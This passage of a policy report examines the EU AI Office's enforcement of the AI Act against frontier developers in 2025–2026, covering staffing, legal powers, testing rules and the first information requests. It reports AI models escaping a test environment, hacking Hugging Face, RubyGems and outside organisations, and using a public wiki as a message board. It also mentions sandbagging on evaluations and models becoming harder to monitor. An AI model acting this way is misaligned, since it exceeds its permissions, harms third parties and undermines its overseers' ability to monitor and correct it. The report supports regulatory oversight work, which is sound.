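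Voss had asked for more staff sooner, with over 200 people in the compliance and safety units by the end of 2025. His benchmark was the team enforcing the DSA, for which Virkkunen had promised 200. That is a reasonable political comparison, but it is little help in estimating how many people it takes to test a model.

On 18 May 2026 Voss and four other MEPs, including Brando Benifei, Parliament's lead on AI, wrote to the Commission. They warned that the office's resourcing "does not appear aligned with the scale and complexity of its foreseen tasks", The Next Web reported. The Next Web lists four systemic risks from the Commission's guidance: biological attacks, loss of control over a model, cyber offence and large-scale manipulation. Forty people, if split evenly, would leave ten to cover each risk across every company and every new model, which supports the MEPs' warning.

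### Contractors and the Scientific Panel

Commissioner Virkkunen told Parliament that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also provides support. A cybersecurity background helps in judging whether a model can hack, but is much less useful for judging biological risks.

Outside contractors can fill some of these gaps. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender that the office prepared in 2025. Five of its six lots each address one type of risk, such as cyber offence or loss of control. For each, contractors run workshops on how harm could occur, build tests, write a standard procedure for assessing the risk and keep monitoring it. The sixth lot pays for software for testing AI agents.

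The office can also call on the Scientific Panel, whose 60 members the European Commission appointed for two-year terms in June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They advise the office and can carry out evaluations if it appoints them to. The panel offers a way around the citizenship rule, since 13 of its members come from outside the EU, according to the Commission's membership list. They include Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI researcher who has also advised the British institute. Membership must still be balanced by nationality, with at most three members from any country.

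Moës does not appear to have commented publicly on the office's staffing since 2023, but he now helps it from outside as a member of the panel, serving in a personal capacity. The panel's members nominated him as vice-chair and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair.

The members have to declare their interests, and the Commission publishes the declarations. Abdalla and Abdalla would consider that too weak. They argue that disclosure only reveals a conflict of interest and that universities should cut or severely limit the relationships that cause it. But a commentary published in Tech Policy Press before the appointments argued that the best experts often have research grants or testing contracts from industry, and that this was acceptable if enough members had no such ties and the panel was impartial as a group.

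Moës's biography shows how hard a strict rule would be to apply. According to the Foresight Institute, he sits on the European steering committee of the Partnership on AI, a body that Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon helped to found and that Abdalla and Abdalla criticise as a vehicle for industry interests. A committee seat is not evidence of bias or payment, and a rule that excluded every such connection would exclude many of the people who follow these companies most closely. The Tech Policy Press approach is more practical for a panel of 60, but it works less well when the office picks two or three members to examine a particular company. Those members should all be free of ties to that company.

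Outsiders can replace permanent staff for work with a clear beginning and end, such as building a test for biological risks or reviewing a method. They are poor substitutes in daily supervision, which means reading confidential reports as they come in, noticing that an update has changed a model, and deciding what to ask for next. The office also needs staff who can tell whether a contractor's test is any good. Christoph considers the pool of independent evaluators even thinner than the office's own team.

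Most panel members also have full-time jobs elsewhere, mainly in universities. The panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October 2026, more than two months after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. Experts who meet months after an incident can help the office learn from it, but the "first-response approach" that Moës called for in 2023 depends on the office's permanent staff.

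## Using the powers against frontier developers (2025–2026)

Moës said in 2023 that a supervisor should be able to understand AI models, cross-examine the evidence about them and stop dangerous development. The AI Act roughly matches his list by giving the Commission powers to ask questions, test models, order changes and impose fines. The Commission has held these powers since 2 August 2026, and by early December it had done no more than ask questions in its most serious cases, those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

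### From questions to a recall

The European Commission's *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* contain the official wording of the powers. Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents a provider must keep under the Act, and any other information needed to check compliance. Each request must include its purpose, a deadline and a warning about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider's lawyers may write the reply, but the provider stays responsible for it. The process is fairly close to cross-examination, because a provider that exaggerates its safety testing in a reply risks a fine.

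Information requests rely on the company's own answers, so Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model itself after consulting the AI Board. The Office can test for ordinary compliance only after it has requested information and found the answers insufficient. It can skip that step when investigating an EU-wide systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Scientific Panel. This exception applies only to models with systemic risk, so frontier developers are more exposed to testing than other providers.

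Under Article 93 the Commission can tell a provider to meet its general duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", so a company's own incident report would not be enough. Oddly, the article sets no such condition for a withdrawal, a much harsher step that need only be "necessary and appropriate". A court would presumably still want to see test results. A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding instead of taking further action.

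Even withdrawing a model from the EU market meets only part of Moës's demand, because the company can keep using it in California and training a more powerful one.

### How large a fine could be

Article 101 caps fines at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the cap is €600 million. Below a turnover of €500 million, the cap is €15 million, so smaller companies can be fined a larger share of their turnover, up to 7.5% for a company with €200 million. The Commission must keep the actual fine proportionate.

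The same cap on fines applies whether a company breaks the Act's rules, gives misleading answers, refuses access to a model or ignores an order. Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to show intent or negligence and hear the company. The EU's top court can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Christoph notes that the maximum is lower than under the Digital Services Act (6%) or the EU's data protection law (4%).

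Deterrence also depends on how likely a fine is. If the company with €20 billion in turnover put the chance of the maximum fine at one in ten, its expected cost would be €60 million, or 0.3% of turnover. A few weeks' lead over a competitor might well be worth more than that.

### Before a model is released

Stan (2026) wrote in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. That is doubtful as a general statement, because the Act's definition of a GPAI model, which appears in Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

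The office has some ways to act earlier. A provider that knows it is building one of the most advanced models has to tell the Commission, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, so the office can start talking with the provider during training. In urgent cases, the Commission can also temporarily keep a model off the market, but only if there is a risk of serious damage, for example to health, and the evidence on first inspection points to a breach of the Act.

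It is unclear when the AI Act covers a model that its developer uses only internally. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can count as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Purely internal processes are an exception, unless the model poses systemic risk. On that reading, the Act might cover an unreleased frontier model that the developer's staff already rely on for everyday work, but probably not one that has only been tested.

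### The Code of Practice as a test of firmness

The Commission had to decide how hard to press the companies over the Code of Practice long before it had these powers. The Code is voluntary, but following it is the simplest way to show compliance with the GPAI rules. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused.

In June 2025, shortly before the final text of the Code appeared, Paul Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Amin Oueslati of The Future Society argued in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was weakening its own position. They objected that some officials were measuring the Code's success by how many large American companies signed it, because a company could then demand a softer text by threatening not to sign. Nearly 1,000 participants had worked on the Code, but Nemitz and Oueslati said that a few US companies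 got private meetings and exclusive access to the latest version.

The incentive they describe is real, but they don't name a safeguard that the Commission gave up to win a signature, so it is hard to tell how much the pressure achieved. Meta's refusal also supports their argument. The company announced it in February 2025, months before the text was final, so its decision can't have depended much on the final wording, and softening the Code to win Meta over would probably have failed.

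Nemitz and Oueslati also pointed out that the Commission could instead give the Code general validity without the companies' signatures. A company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act and show that its own methods work equally well, which takes considerable effort. Under the Commission's guidelines, Christoph reports, non-signatories can also expect more requests for information and more detailed questions than signatories. If the Commission applies that difference consistently, it has little need to bargain for signatures.

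### A year of dialogue

In the year before enforcement began, the office discussed safety practices with the providers in what it calls technical compliance dialogues. The European Commission describes these as its "first tool of choice" and said they would continue after August 2026, with formal powers reserved for cases where talking was not enough.

Dialogue makes sense for a new regulator, since both sides are still working out what a good risk assessment looks like. But it worked less well when a company was slow to give the office what it wanted. The Next Web reported in July 2026 that the office and its outside evaluators had struggled for months to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The Commission responded by promising a blueprint for structured access.

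The US government blocked Mythos 5 for a time in June, so Anthropic may not have been the only obstacle to access. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September. The access came within six weeks of the new powers taking effect. That may be a coincidence, but a company has less reason to delay access when the Commission can compel the company to provide it.

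### Rules for testing, and what the critics wanted

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how testing and fining work in practice. The European Commission can ask for a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and for the same access as the company's own employees have. It can also require the company to switch off logs that would record what the testers do. The regulation came into force on 10 August, eight days after the powers themselves took effect.

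*Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, explained why ordinary customer access is not enough for testing a model. METR warned that its tests of OpenAI's o3 were not robust to a model deliberately underperforming. Access to the model's internals gives testers a better chance of noticing this. Uuk welcomed the draft's strong access rules but asked for changes elsewhere, and the Commission made only some of them.

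| What the Future of Life Institute wanted | Final regulation |
|---|---|
| Outside experts must declare their interests | yes |
| The Commission can dismiss an expert who is no longer independent | yes |
| No jobs with providers for 12 months after an evaluation | no |
| Emergency measures during proceedings as well as before them | only before |
| Explicit protection for the identity of companies that complain | no |
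| Rules for penalties that grow until a company complies | no |
| Published summaries of the findings | no |
| Access to the model without its safety measures | not stated, but employee-level access could cover it |

Protection for complainants looks like the most serious omission. Moës worried about downstream companies that depend on a few model providers. Those companies are well placed to notice problems with a model and can complain to the Commission, but a provider that learns who complained could charge that company more or cut off its access.

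The limit on emergency measures matters less than it appears to, because the Commission can still order a withdrawal under Article 93 after it opens proceedings. The rules on experts are also defensible for now, since even the institute wanted to let people come straight from AI companies until August 2028 because there are so few qualified testers. The rules require the Commission to check for contracts with providers in at least the previous 12 months, whereas the EU's medicines agency excludes experts employed by industry in the previous three years.

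Lawmakers also amended the Act that summer, through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). The package delayed the rules for high-risk AI but left Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 unchanged. The Commission had mainly wanted to widen the office's remit, including to AI built into the largest platforms and search engines (Marcelin, *Enforcement of the AI Act*, 2026).

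A Council negotiating draft included the power to inspect premises and question staff when supervising AI systems, according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*. This power would also be useful against model providers, but Articles 91 to 93 don't give the Commission a right to enter a developer's offices.

### The first four months

The office sent its first formal requests to GPAI providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Commissioner Virkkunen confirmed them in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. The office asked more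 than 30 companies about copyright.

The letters were titled "Simple request for information". In the Omnibus talks, national governments used "simple request" to mean a request that a company may ignore, though the company risks a fine if it distorts the data. Article 91 doesn't distinguish simple requests from others and obliges providers to answer. But Euractiv reports that the Commission would send a second request before fining a company for not answering, so the Commission seems to have chosen a gentler procedure than the Act requires.

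The hardest cases involve models that escaped from tests. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. The MEP Brando Benifei complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Anthropic then disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

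In September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board, and the Commission said the company had filed an incident report. The same month, researchers revealed that in May OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI had filed no formal report on that attack.

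Providers must report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but the Act leaves it unclear how serious an incident has to be. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the Hugging Face hack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. This ambiguity is a problem for a supervisor that relies on companies to tell it when something has gone wrong. The Commission could reduce it by publishing examples of incidents it expects companies to report.

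On 11 September the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that AI companies should "get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. The Commission then took the much milder step of demanding information from OpenAI and Anthropic, which dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient.

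In November the Commission followed up by asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

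Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents these cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Lawyers have argued that it doesn't, because of the research exemption. Bloomberg's sources suggested getting around the exemption by treating the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. That argument should be easier to make for a model already on sale in Europe, because its provider must assess its risks whether or not a particular accident happened in a test. The lawyers' objection looks strong for a model that nobody outside the company has used.

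### Secrets, security and the threat to leave

Before the Act took effect, Bhatti warned in *Two Key Moves the EU's New AI Office Should Make* that companies forced to share trade secrets might avoid the EU. She also feared that information about models could reach hostile states. She was writing mainly about published summaries of training data, but both worries apply more strongly to weights and source code.

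The implementing regulation resolves most of the first concern. The Commission may disclose business secrets in its files only under strict conditions, and outside experts must keep what they see confidential and maintain security protocols. A company can object to an expert it considers unsuitable.

Security is a harder problem, because anyone who steals a model's weights has the model, and a company that has switched off its logs for an evaluation may not notice the theft. The regulation lets the Commission demand that a company switch off its logs only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. It would be safer to test on the company's own servers wherever possible, and to have a third party keep the logs so that the company cannot watch the tests but somebody can still investigate a leak.

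Nemitz and Oueslati are skeptical of complaints that new rules are unworkable. Google once claimed that it could not handle requests to remove search results under Europe's "right to be forgotten", but now processes hundreds of thousands a year. Carmakers have often complained about emission limits and then met them. These examples suggest that companies are unlikely to leave such a large market entirely. But releasing a new model later in Europe, or without some of its features, is cheaper for an AI company than leaving.

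That is also a problem for the Commission, because removing a popular model would hurt the European businesses that use it, and they would complain loudly. Cornelißen advises project managers to rehearse switching to a second provider or a self-hosted model, in case the EU restricts the one they use. An order against one version or one dangerous function would do less damage, so companies are more likely to believe the Commission would issue it.

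### What would make the threat credible

The DSA is the closest precedent. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the law's main duties taking effect in August 2023, and Christoph thinks this led other platforms to take the law more seriously. But the Commission didn't fine X until December 2025, 28 months after the duties began. At that pace, the first fine under the GPAI rules would come around the end of 2028. AI companies replace their models much faster than that. ENISA was testing GPT-6 Astra less than two months after the Hugging Face hack, which involved an earlier OpenAI flagship.

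In November, The Future Society and two other organisations asked EU leaders to ensure the Commission uses its full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market. Uuk reports that their open letter also asked the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers claim about computing power and test results. Verification should come first, because the Commission cannot order a company to reduce a systemic risk without an evaluation, and its threats of a recall will not be credible if it has never tested a model under its own powers. It could start by evaluating a model already on the market, where the research exemption is not in dispute, and it would not need to suspect a breach.

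Gardhouse and colleagues, two of whom work at The Future Society, argue that occasional checks are poorly suited to AI agents because agents act on their own and adapt after release. The office would therefore need to repeat its tests when a model changes and regularly ask for records of what the provider's monitoring has found.

The Commission could also accept binding commitments, for example on how a company isolates models during tests. This would be quicker than a fine, and the Commission can reopen a case if the company breaks them. But the commitments have to be specific enough to check, such as cutting test environments off from the internet and letting the AI Office inspect them. A commitment to "strengthen safeguards" would be too vague to be of any use.

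If the Commission wants an early fine, a misleading or incomplete answer to a request is probably its best target. It would have to prove that the answer was wrong and that the company was at least negligent, but it could largely avoid the argument over whether the Act covers a model that escaped from a test. The maximum fine is the same 3% of turnover.
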